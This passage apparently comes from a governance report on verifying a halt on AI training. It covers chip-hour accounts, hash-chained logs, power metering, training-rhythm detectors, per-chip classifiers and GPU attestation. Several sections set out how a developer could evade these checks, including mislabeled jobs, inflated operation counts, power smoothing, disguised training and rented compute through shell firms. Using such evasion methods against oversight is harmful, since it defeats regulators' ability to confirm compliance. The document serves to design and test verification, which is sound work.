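Repairs are easier to test against outside figures. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace around 37 a month. Even if every replacement took an eight-accelerator server out of use for a week, the total would be only 50,000 chip-hours, a fourteenth of the repairs entry in the table. The rest would have to be crashed servers, network faults and planned maintenance, which generate tickets. The study's rate is based on about five replacements a year on older chips, so a new site could honestly report a rate several times higher, but perhaps not fifty times higher.

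### What a 2% remainder could hide

Two per cent of 72 million chip-hours is 1.44 million, equivalent to 2,000 accelerators running all month. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the halt forbids.

If the order forbids only new flagship models, a 2% remainder looks tolerable for a while. Even on Epoch AI's lowest figures, a run like GPT-4.5's took 86 million H100-hours, which would take five years to collect from the remainder on H100s and about two years on chips two and a half times as fast. Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of chips over several months is lower, and a remainder of 2,000 accelerators that recurs every month is at the edge of it. Applying their buffer of half the overall limit would reduce the allowed remainder here to 1%.

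An unexplained 2% is too much for a halt on research. The extrapolation from Barnett's data put a typical innovation in 2028 at one to two million chip-hours, so the remainder at this site could supply about one such project each month, or 750 to 1,800 projects the size of GPT-2. Remainders add up across sites, so a developer with ten data centers like this one and a company-wide limit of a million unexplained chip-hours would have to explain all but 0.14% of the total.

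How the remainder is spread across machines and hours also matters, and a percentage doesn't show this. Two per cent of every accelerator's time is 29 minutes a day. If those minutes fall at random moments on scattered machines, a developer could fit short experiments into them but would struggle to train a large model. If the 2% consists of 2,000 neighbouring accelerators on one fast network for the whole month, the developer could use them for a serious training run. The verifier should therefore ask for the remainder by rack and by hour, not just a single figure for the site.

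The verifier should also look at how the remainder changes over time. Clock errors and lost log entries should shift the account in both directions, so that some racks appear to have used more hours than they had. A remainder that is always positive, or that jumps when the halt begins, is harder to explain by poor record-keeping. The verifier needs to draw up accounts before the halt to know what remainder is normal. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft by Cankaya, recommends testing a verification system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like and where they come from. For a halt, that could mean accounting for an ordinary month or two, with no penalty for gaps.

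If the gap stays unexplained, the verifier can sample more heavily in the racks concerned or recount the hardware. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency commonly does a recount when a nuclear facility's records don't balance, and that the agency describes this as slow and costly.

### Who writes the logs

A hash chain stops the developer's engineers from editing the scheduler log unnoticed. A hash function $H$ turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way of finding a second record that gives the same string. Each new log entry $r_i$ goes into the function together with the previous hash:

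$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

The latest hash thus depends on every entry before it, so altering a line from three weeks ago changes all the later hashes. The developer sends the verifier the latest hash every day, or every hour, as a commitment. The hash is a few dozen characters long and doesn't reveal the log. When the verifier later asks for a particular week's entries, it recomputes the chain and compares the result with the commitments it already holds.

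Each log entry should include a random number, because entries are often predictable enough that the verifier could otherwise test guesses such as "training, 512 accelerators" against the hash. The developer also has to submit the commitment before the verifier chooses what to inspect. Otherwise, the developer could alter only the entries it knows will be checked.

These measures don't guarantee that an entry is true. An engineer who labels a training run "customer service" when it starts will still produce a valid chain. The commitment only makes the developer settle on an account before knowing what it will be asked, and keep any lie consistent with all the other records from the same hour.

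The developer could also lose the log, or claim to have lost it. A copy held by a third party, such as the cloud provider or an accounting firm, guards against both. The copy can be encrypted, with the developer holding the key, as long as the verifier can compel the developer to hand over the key. Customer requests are more sensitive than job records, since they may contain medical or business secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days unless something looks wrong, storing them locally and encrypted, or letting large customers keep their own logs and submit them on request. The verifier could also choose a random sample from the hashes and have the developer store only the requests in the sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it.

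Records kept by a second party with different interests are better evidence than a developer's own records, however thoroughly those are hashed. For a developer that rents its clusters, the obvious second party is the cloud provider. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and talked to people about what providers record. Providers already held billing data, including the hardware a customer requested and the hours used, which Heim and colleagues judged highly difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. To keep the service healthy, they also collected data on power consumption and network traffic between servers. Some recorded how busy each accelerator was. A customer can disguise these operational readings only by changing the job itself, which would probably slow it down.

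By design, providers don't usually see the customer's code, data or model settings. They can confirm, for example, that the developer had 100,000 accelerators from March to June and roughly how hard the chips worked, but not what they were used for. A developer that reserves a whole data center under a long contract may also pay for every hour whether or not it uses the chips, in which case the bill shows the total hours but not how many were idle. Providers may also have a stake in the developer, as Microsoft, Amazon and Google have in OpenAI or Anthropic, so their records are not fully independent.

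When a company owns its data centers, no outside provider records its compute use. Heim and colleagues thought such a company shouldn't escape the rules by treating its use as internal, and would hold it to the same record-keeping as a provider with customers. The verifier would then get the same kinds of records, but one company would write both the provider's and the customer's.

Utilization readings can be less reliable than their precision suggests. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that current GPUs provide little trustworthy information about their own use and that a well-resourced opponent can modify or virtualize them. Even an untampered reading can mislead. Nvidia's standard utilization figure is the share of time during which any program was running on the chip, so a trivial program can register as 100%.

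The verifier therefore wants readings that reach it by separate routes. The scheduler log, the utilization log and the dashboard may all pass through software that the developer administers, in which case their agreement proves little. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with an electricity meter on each server's power unit, sealed and in view of a camera, which would not rely on that software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a single meter for a whole facility and tests the method on simulated data. The verifier can also check declared customer service against evidence from the customers, who should have received the declared tokens and, in most cases, paid for them.

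### Accounts that balance and are still wrong

An account can cover every chip-hour and still conceal a prohibited job. The simplest way is to mislabel the job. Suppose the log shows 4,000 accelerators serving an approved model throughout June. The inventory shows that the chips exist, the bill shows that the developer rented them, and the utilization readings show that they were busy. All of these records would look the same if the chips had spent June training. Electricity readings may expose some of these swaps, but they can't confirm by themselves that the declared work ran, so *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explicitly assumes that it did. Kimpson found that a monitor that learns the normal pattern from a recording of declared work can miss hidden training if the operator trained during the recording.

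The account shows that every chip-hour has a label, but checking that the labels are correct requires other evidence, mainly from rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results.

A subtler trick is to run the declared job honestly but claim that it took longer than it did. Accelerators rarely reach their theoretical speed, and Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90% of peak, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. To turn a job into chip-hours, the verifier divides the operations it required by what a chip can do in an hour:

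$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilization}}.$$

A month of customer service might require $10^{25}$ operations on chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second. The work takes 13.9 million chip-hours at 20% of peak and 11.1 million at 25%. A developer that reaches 25% but reports 20% can balance its account while hiding 2.8 million chip-hours of other work, nearly twice the remainder in the example.

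Baker and colleagues propose assuming that the developer worked efficiently. The verifier credits the job with only the hours a well-tuned system would have needed and counts the rest as unexplained. This stops a cheating developer from hiding chip-hours behind claimed inefficiency, but it also leaves unexplained hours for an honest developer whose software is mediocre or who keeps spare capacity so that customers get quick replies. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed efficiency on what companies achieve in practice, and even helping the developer reach it. For a domestic halt, the months before the order would be a good guide to a developer's normal efficiency, unless it saw the order coming and slowed down in advance.

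The developer can also inflate the number of operations it declares, and Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The developer could claim to have run the same job, or nearly the same one, more often than it did. The verifier can search the declared jobs for duplicates and expect the developer to store and reuse results, as a cost-conscious company would. The developer could also submit code full of calculations that contribute nothing, then skip them when running the job. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest trick to counter, though a compiler, an AI model that reads code, or a comparison between the compute claimed and the quality of the resulting model might expose it. Finally, the developer could declare inference whose outputs it can predict with less compute, for instance by using a smaller model that gives the same answers. The verifier can ask for the intermediate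 values inside the declared model and check that they are reproducible.

Legitimate training repeats computation too. A training program often discards intermediate results and recomputes them because fetching them from memory would be slower, so the chip performs more operations than the mathematics of the model strictly requires. A verifier who estimates operations from physical measurements has to allow for this, and a developer could hide other computation within that allowance. Baker and colleagues mention capping the ratio of performed to necessary operations. The strictest cap would ban recomputation altogether, which would make training considerably less efficient.

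Some jobs on accelerators aren't AI, such as physics simulations or graphics. These have no model weights to compare with an approved list, so a developer could falsely attribute unexplained chip-hours to them. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer move such work to other kinds of chips, or let the verifier inspect it openly where it isn't sensitive. During a halt, moving it seems easier, because an AI developer should have little of it.

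### Compute outside the account

The account covers only the chips on the list, and even detailed schemes for monitoring known clusters have this limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data center so that the developer can later show that its declared jobs match the recorded traffic, but it excludes hidden compute from its scope.

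Renting compute is the easiest way for a developer to evade a halt. It could lease a few thousand accelerators from a provider it has never used, or have a subsidiary or friendly start-up lease them. Each provider sees only its own customers, and several modest contracts attract less attention than a large one. Avellar and Grunewald consider the same problem for export controls and propose audits in which each provider uses allocation logs and bills to total the compute it supplied to each customer. They think providers would probably also need a platform for sharing information, modelled on the arrangements banks use to detect fraud. They suggest reports twice a year, which would be too infrequent for a three-month halt.

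Customer identity is the weak point. Heim and colleagues found that customers could fake much of the information that providers collect about them, though they thought proper identity checks were feasible for the few customers who rent at this scale. Avellar and Grunewald would also compare a customer's compute use with its line of business. A provider should call a company that has four employees and no product but rents 3,000 accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald expect a sophisticated actor to evade this check by setting up or buying a company whose business would explain the demand.

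Foreign sites raise a legal problem more than a technical one. A government can order a developer in its jurisdiction to list every cluster it uses anywhere and punish it for omissions, but it can't easily send inspectors to a data center in another country or demand a foreign provider's records. The verifier would have to rely on the developer's list, records of its payments, and whatever the host government was willing to share. An order could forbid the developer to use any site the verifier can't access. Using such a site would then at least be a violation, and no one would need to prove what ran there.

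Undeclared chips that the developer owns are the remaining gap. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain, starting at the factories if possible, rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced accelerators, while a hidden site may be hard to find. Tracking works better for chips sold after it begins. For chips already sold, the verifier has to reconstruct the history from invoices, and second-hand purchases through small resellers may have left few records. If the developer buys use of a competitor's model by the token, those purchases don't appear in any inventory, but they do appear in the developer's payments.

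How much of this reporting already exists depends on laws that were not written for a halt. When Heim and colleagues published their paper in 2024, a since-revoked executive order was about to require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The requirement did not cover American customers, and the paper recommended extending it to those using compute at frontier scale.

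As of July 2026, the reporting and record-keeping duties that Avellar and Grunewald describe mostly concern exported chips. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically. Certain chip factories report every quarter on some of the designers they supply. Validated end users, which are data centers specially authorized to receive controlled chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules don't require such logs. Export regulations don't directly cover access to chips through the cloud. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate that access. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported chips to have some means of verifying their location.

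A government that wants chip-hour accounts from a domestic developer would have to require them in the halt order, from cloud providers as well as the developer. Most of the necessary records already exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which makes pessimistic assumptions about trust between states, concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others need major investment in new infrastructure. Inventories, bills and scheduler logs don't need that investment. A provider could hand over its billing records within days, but a complete inventory of a large developer's accelerators, checked on site, would probably take weeks. That delay would give the developer time to decide what to leave out.

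## Monitoring power draw

Most of the records behind a chip-hour account come from the developer or its cloud provider. A power meter that the verifier installs and seals gives evidence that neither of them produces. A developer can't run an accelerator without drawing power from somewhere. How much the verifier can conclude from a reading depends on where the meter is and what the order forbids.

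### Where the meter sits

A meter on the cable that feeds a whole site measures the combined power draw of the accelerators, cooling, lights and offices. This includes any machines on that supply that are missing from the developer's list, but the meter can't show which racks used the power.

A meter on a single rack does not measure the power used by the cooling plant. The verifier can match each reading to the serial numbers in that rack, which makes it easy to notice a rack that draws full power while the developer reports it as idle. AI racks have gone from about 120 kilowatts each to several hundred, according to *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers.

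The most detailed power readings come from a probe clamped around the cable that supplies one accelerator. It measures the current's magnetic field hundreds of thousands or even millions of times a second, and can distinguish the phases of a single training step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that such probes need physical access and that the authority would probably have to monitor continuously on site. They also cite work in which researchers recovered a model's weights, and even users' text, from the physical emissions of chips, so a developer would have good reason to object to 100,000 of these probes. A site meter reveals far less, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a verification meeting co-hosted by the research group FAR.AI, treats the coarseness of such sensors as an advantage where leaks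 are the main worry.

Accelerators also report their own power draw through the manufacturer's software. These readings are easy to collect but have the same weakness as the utilization logs.

### From energy to busy accelerators

The verifier can turn an energy reading into a rough count of busy chips with

$$E = N \times (P_{\text{idle}}\, s_{\text{idle}} + P_{\text{load}}\, s_{\text{busy}}) \times O \times T.$$

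$E$ is the energy used, $N$ the number of chips and $T$ the time. $P_{\text{idle}}$ and $P_{\text{load}}$ are the power an idle and a busy chip draw, and $s_{\text{idle}}$ and $s_{\text{busy}}$ are the shares of time chips spend in each state. $O$ is the facility overhead, the ratio of total site power to the power that reaches the computers. ASHRAE gives values near 1.10 for integrated liquid-cooled sites and about 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional ones.

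Published power measurements exist for the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that idle A100s drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on the workload they had just run. Kimpson and colleagues put a fully loaded A100 at about 370 watts. Newer chips draw more (Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts), but the same arithmetic applies.

For example, if a site has 100,000 A100s that each draw 370 watts when busy and 80 watts when idle, and the chips are busy 85% of the time, the average chip draws 0.85 × 370 + 0.15 × 80 = 326.5 watts. With an overhead of 1.10, the site draws 35.9 megawatts and uses 25.9 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month. A verifier who reads that total from the meter can run the calculation backwards to get 85%. This example counts only the accelerators, and a real estimate would add the servers' processors, memory and network equipment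 to both the busy and idle figures.

If the meter is accurate to 0.5%, it can be off by 180 kilowatts here. An accelerator that goes from idle to full load adds 290 watts at the chip and 319 at the meter, so about 560 accelerators could run at full load within the meter's error. Over the month they would supply 405,000 chip-hours, a little under half of what a typical research innovation might need in 2028 on Barnett's trend. With an error of 5%, the tolerance that *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* adopts for the energy counter built into Nvidia's chips, about 5,600 accelerators could run undetected.

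The meter is usually the smallest problem. Each row below keeps the true reading at 25.9 gigawatt-hours and changes one assumption.

| What the verifier got wrong | Estimated busy share | Error in accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 0 |
| The meter reads 0.5% high | 85.6% | about 560 |
| Idle chips draw 63 watts, not 80 | 85.8% | about 830 |
| Overhead is 1.08, not 1.10 | 87.1% | about 2,100 |
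| Busy chips draw 5% less than 370 watts | 90.8% | about 5,800 |

Rack meters remove most of the uncertainty about overhead. They are also much better than a site total for checking claims about idle time, because a busy A100 draws more than four times as much power as an idle one. A busy chip's draw is harder to determine because it depends on the job.

It also matters that a busy chip can do a lot of work or a little for the same electricity. On one A100, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that an arithmetic operation cost anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mostly depending on the numerical precision. The paper asks how much undeclared work a perfect meter could fail to exclude. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, so the most that can hide is

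$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\, C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy that a declared operation might need, $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about background energy, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy that a hidden operation could need. More declared work can hide more undeclared work but leaves less of the chip free for it, so the worst case occurs when declared work fills about 42% of the chip's capacity.

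In that worst case, the hidden work is 1.16 times the most the chip could do at the declared precision. The figure can exceed one because chips run faster at lower precision. Real schedules may never reach this upper bound, but in a test with two runs of equal total energy, one hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware and also knows the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet observe reliably from outside. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must resemble the language-model computations measured in the paper, and to 0.059 if the chip was warm throughout.

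The paper doesn't extend the bound from one chip to a site. If 0.059 did apply to a site, it would equal 5,900 accelerators in the example. An energy total can therefore reveal large errors in a chip-hour account, but it is too imprecise to detect a research project.

### Confirming that machines are off

Power readings are most useful when the order requires the machines to be off. The example site draws 35.9 megawatts in normal use and 8.8 megawatts with every accelerator idle. With the racks disconnected, perhaps 500 kilowatts would remain for lights, security and pumps. Even if all of that secretly went to accelerators at full load, it could run only about 1,350 A100s, or about 700 chips with the H100's power rating. A 0.5% error on a 500-kilowatt reading is 2.5 kilowatts, enough for about seven A100s. The verifier then needs to find out what the 500 kilowatts are for, which an electrician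 can do by switching off circuits one at a time.

An order should therefore require racks to be disconnected, not just idle. An idle accelerator can start a job within seconds, and the power drawn by a few hundred busy chips would be too small to detect within the uncertainty around 8.8 megawatts. Disconnection also simplifies metering, because any reading on a rack's supply needs an explanation. A meter that records cumulative energy use covers the nights and weekends when no inspector is present.

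A meter at the utility's connection doesn't measure power generated on site, so a site with its own turbines could run at full load while the meter read zero. Large sites have backup generators and batteries, and ASHRAE recommends that AI data centers combine steady sources such as turbines or nuclear power with storage that responds quickly. The verifier can meter every source, or meter the racks, which are downstream of all the sources. Batteries are less of a concern over a long halt, because a 36 megawatt-hour battery would run the example site for about an hour and then have to recharge through a metered cable.

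Measuring heat gives a second check that doesn't depend on where the electricity came from. Nearly all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and in a liquid-cooled site the coolant carries most of it away. If the coolant leaves the racks no warmer than it arrived, the chips on that loop are off.

When a developer rents part of a data center, the other tenants keep drawing power, so the site total never gets near zero and its normal variation could hide a good deal of computing by the developer. The verifier needs readings from the developer's own racks, and needs to trace the cables to make sure that a "disconnected" rack has no second feed. The same applies when an order shuts down the developer's research racks but leaves its customer service running. Inventory checks also have to continue, because someone could move accelerators out of the room and run them elsewhere.

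### The rhythm of a training run

If the machines stay on, the verifier has to work out from their power draw what kind of job they are running. Large training runs are easier to recognize because their accelerators work in step. In each iteration they all compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange gradients. Based on published measurements, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this cycle repeats about once a second, that computing takes up 55% to 80% of it, and that power drops by about 30% during the exchange. These changes add up across a large cluster, and Scher and Thiergart cite swings of tens of megawatts during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

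When chips serve customers, the software adds and removes requests at every step, so the chips' small power fluctuations spread over many frequencies and have no shared rhythm. Processing a prompt takes more power than generating the answer, but prompts arrive at random. Over a day, total draw should follow demand and rise when customers are awake. If a cluster that supposedly serves the public draws the same power at 4 a.m. as during the day, that is worth questioning. Research agents working through the night would produce this flat draw, but a company might also produce it by filling quiet hours with bulk jobs that customers don't need at once.

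Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for the training rhythm at a site meter. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because every iteration waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down for all sorts of reasons. The method cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a bright line that moves slowly from frame to frame. Let $L_{k,j}$ be the strength of frequency band $k$ in frame $j$, compared with the typical strength in that frame. The score over $n$ frames is

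$$V = \frac{1}{n} \max_{k_1, \dots, k_n} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{n} L_{k_j, j} - \sum_{j=2}^{n} |k_j - k_{j-1}| \right].$$

The first sum is larger for a path that stays on strong bands, and the second is a penalty for jumping between bands. Training scores high because the path can follow the drifting line. Inference scores low because its fluctuations don't stay at one frequency for long.

The detector found at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. With a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency, detection fell from 98% to 23% once the rhythm drifted. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the high and low phases blur together and detection drops to 32%. Even an accurate meter would be useless here if it reported only a total every few minutes.

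All of these recordings came from a simulation. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but facility-scale recordings are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the model of inference without checking it against measured data. They plan a test on real clusters. Some harmless equipment and workloads would probably also cause alarms, because the power controller of an A100 produces a slow oscillation and bulk inference can have a regular cycle.

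In a further simulation, a developer who knew how the detector worked rearranged training to escape it. Eight kinds of change mostly failed. The most successful hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a verifier who combined the evidence over a whole day still flagged 87% of those runs. In a small experiment, that change also required 93% more computing to reach the same result, a large burden for a developer trying to gain a lead in secret.

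The larger problem for verifying a research halt is that research jobs can be much smaller than the runs the detector was tested on. In the main simulations, the target run used 90% of the site's computing power. The detector also found runs that used a fifth, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't try smaller shares. A fifth of the example site is 20,000 accelerators, whereas using a million chip-hours in a month takes only about 1,400. The detector is meant to ignore small training and fine-tuning runs, so the simulated "innocent" site included a few. Reinforcement learning also poses a problem because much of it is inference.

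### Smoothing for the grid's sake

ASHRAE warns that swings of tens of megawatts every second can threaten the stability of a utility's grid, and engineers have started to remove them. Proposed equipment includes an electronic filter in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) and combined energy storage in *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026). Nvidia has added power smoothing to its recent chips, which limits how fast their draw rises and falls.

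A developer can therefore have a legitimate reason to smooth out the power swings that a verifier looks for. Kimpson and colleagues found that their detector tolerates partial smoothing. When the simulated power system removed half of the swing at the training frequency, detection fell by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90% or more, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. They didn't simulate storage large enough to absorb the whole swing, which would leave no signal at the site meter.

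Smoothing can hide the swings in power draw caused by training, so the meter should sit between the chips and whatever does the smoothing. If batteries at the edge of a hall absorb the swings, they can still be measured between the batteries and the racks, or at the batteries themselves, which charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the rack, the meter has to be closer to the chips, and smoothing inside the chip may leave no convenient place for one. A government drafting a halt order could first ask for drawings of the power system, and should not treat a flat reading as proof that nobody is training.

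### Classifying jobs chip by chip

Probes and counters on individual accelerators could find smaller jobs, and three studies from 2026 tested how well. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the supply of one H200, an Nvidia data-center GPU, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models in training and inference, and of 25 other workloads such as an idle chip. A program trained on some of the models sorted recordings of the others into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The most distinctive feature of training was the weight update. Memory speed limits that step, so the current briefly becomes quieter. The result barely changed when they kept only one sample in 256, so a practical sensor could be much slower than the laboratory one.

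They then acted as a developer might and tried four methods of making training resemble inference, which produced 680 more recordings. The program had not been trained on any of these, and on the hardest of the four methods it detected only 30% to 74% of training, depending on the model. After it was trained on examples of the other three, it detected 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that looks for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The four methods slowed training by 28% to 69%.

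In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power, temperature, utilization, memory use and clock speed. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, in machines with up to eight chips, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier, covering 20 families of disguise in all. Accuracy averaged about 92% on families the classifier had not yet seen, but was 43% to 87% on the hardest. A classifier trained on one kind of data-center chip usually worked on another. The results assume that the developer can't alter the readings. Ensuring this would take hardware protections, which Rahman and Tajdari treat as a requirement still to be met.

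Kimpson's detector learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows for every kind of disguise he tried. In a full day's recording, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. However, the disguises didn't adapt to the detector, and the detector depends heavily on its reference recordings. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the detector usually raises constant alarms whenever that work runs, so somebody will notice. Training during the reference recordings, as described earlier, triggers no such alarms. Kimpson suggests that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training to check that the alarm goes off.

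A domestic regulator is well placed to classify workloads by their power draw. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a hostile state, but easier if the verifier gets temporary access to the developer's code, because it can then collect correctly labelled examples on the actual machines. A court order can give a regulator that access.

The error rates look worse at scale. Before the rounds of disguise, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that weren't training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,600 of the example site's 85,000 busy accelerators at any time, more than the 1,400 that a million-chip-hour project would need. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Combining readings across a rack or over several hours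 should reduce these numbers a lot if the errors are independent, but none of the three studies tested anything larger than a single server.

An alarm from Kimpson's detector also shows only that the work was undeclared. The detector raised alarms almost continuously during ordinary non-AI computing, and it reacted the same way to a training run that discarded every update. The other classifiers identify training but not its purpose, and none of the three would flag research agents running on an approved model.

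Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of sources. Both probe studies used an H200 hosted by Amodo, which lists power analysis among its projects but has given no results. Amodo also describes a testbed at Lucid Computing, a verification start-up, with racks of H100 servers and a government-funded team whose job is to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones.

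## Workload attestation: signed statements from the hardware

A verifier who reads power signals has to infer the job from its side effects. A trustworthy record made on the accelerator would be far more specific, because the chip handles the weights and data directly. Through a process called attestation, many data-center chips can already sign a description of the low-level software they are running, which cloud customers check before sending private data to a rented machine. Workload attestation would extend this process to jobs, giving the verifier a signed record showing, for example, that a particular chip ran inference on a particular model from Monday to Thursday.

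Baker and colleagues think evidence from the chip could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other technical method. They also think it has the most severe security problems, because the chip being checked produces the evidence.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the process for Nvidia's H100 from experiments, patents and public talks, because most of the design is secret. It has five steps:

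1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into tiny fuses on the chip. Every chip gets a different key, and nobody can change it later. Nvidia also signs a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip.
2. When the chip starts, it first runs a small program in permanent memory. This program loads the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, and rejects any firmware without a valid Nvidia signature. This check is secure boot.
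3. During startup the chip also hashes its firmware and security settings. Engineers call these hashes measurements. The chip creates a second key pair for signing reports and uses the factory key to certify it.
4. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, 64 records of measurements, and the driver and firmware versions. The random number stops the developer from sending an old report.
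5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, downloads the expected measurements for those software versions, and compares them with the report. If any measurement differs, the chip is not in its expected state.

Secure boot isn't enough by itself. Gu and colleagues point out that firmware with a valid signature can still be an old version with a known flaw, and that whoever controls the server can change the chip's security settings. The attestation report lets the verifier detect both problems.

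An attestation report describes the chip only at the moment the chip produces it. Someone could reset the chip five minutes later and start it with different settings, so a verifier checking a three-month halt has to request reports repeatedly or find other evidence that the chip has not restarted.

Nvidia also runs a service that carries out the last step for the customer. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, describe how it compares the report with the reference values and returns a signed result. This saves effort, but a government can run the comparison itself and probably should, to depend less on Nvidia.

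### What current chips can attest

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every item that the company's attestation software can return for an accelerator. The table compares that list with what a verifier would want to know during a halt.

| What the verifier wants to know | What the attestation result contains |
|---|---|
| Whether the chip is genuine, and which one it is | Hardware model, unique identifier, status of the certificates |
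| Whether it runs software that Nvidia released | Driver and firmware versions, and whether the measurements match |
| Whether secure boot is on and debugging is off | An entry for each |
| Whether the report is fresh | Whether the random number matches |
| Whether a job is running, and since when | Nothing |
| Which model is in memory | Nothing |
| Whether the job is training or inference | Nothing |
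| What the chip ran last week | Nothing |

The accelerator's report covers only part of a server. Nvidia designed attestation for confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software computer whose memory the server's owner can't read. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), this requires an Intel processor with the TDX feature or an AMD processor with the SEV feature. The processor signs its own report, which includes a hash of the software the virtual machine started with. Intel offers a service that checks this report together with those of the attached Nvidia accelerators (Intel, 2026). Some network hardware can attest too. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the BlueField-3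 network processor provides hashes of its firmware and hardware configuration.

These arrangements cover no more than a single server. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe modes for Nvidia's two latest generations of data-center chips, Hopper and Blackwell, in which a virtual machine can use up to eight accelerators. In the mode that Nvidia's release notes describe as generally available on the Blackwell B200, each virtual machine gets one accelerator. A training run on 10,000 accelerators would therefore involve at least 1,250 virtual machines, each with its own report, and no report would describe the whole run.

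Most AI jobs slow down only modestly. The accelerator computes on unencrypted data in its own memory, so the arithmetic is about as fast as before, but encryption slows transfers between the processor and the accelerator. Switching over may be a bigger obstacle. Gu and colleagues note that applications can run unchanged but that the drivers and other software underneath need substantial changes, which a developer with 100,000 accelerators could not make overnight.

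### Approved software, unknown job

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia wanted customers' existing programs to run unmodified in confidential mode. A chip that passes every attestation check will therefore run any program its user gives it. One server could be answering customers' questions while another with an identical report trains a successor model.

Confidential computing also protects the customer inside the virtual machine, who during a halt is the developer being verified. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker is an outsider or a dishonest administrator who controls the cloud company's server. Confidential mode would shield the developer's jobs from the cloud company and the verifier. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that full confidential mode disables the chip's performance counters and limits remote management to anonymous readings of the card's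 health. A government that ordered a developer to switch the whole cluster to this mode might therefore lose some of the cloud provider's utilization records.

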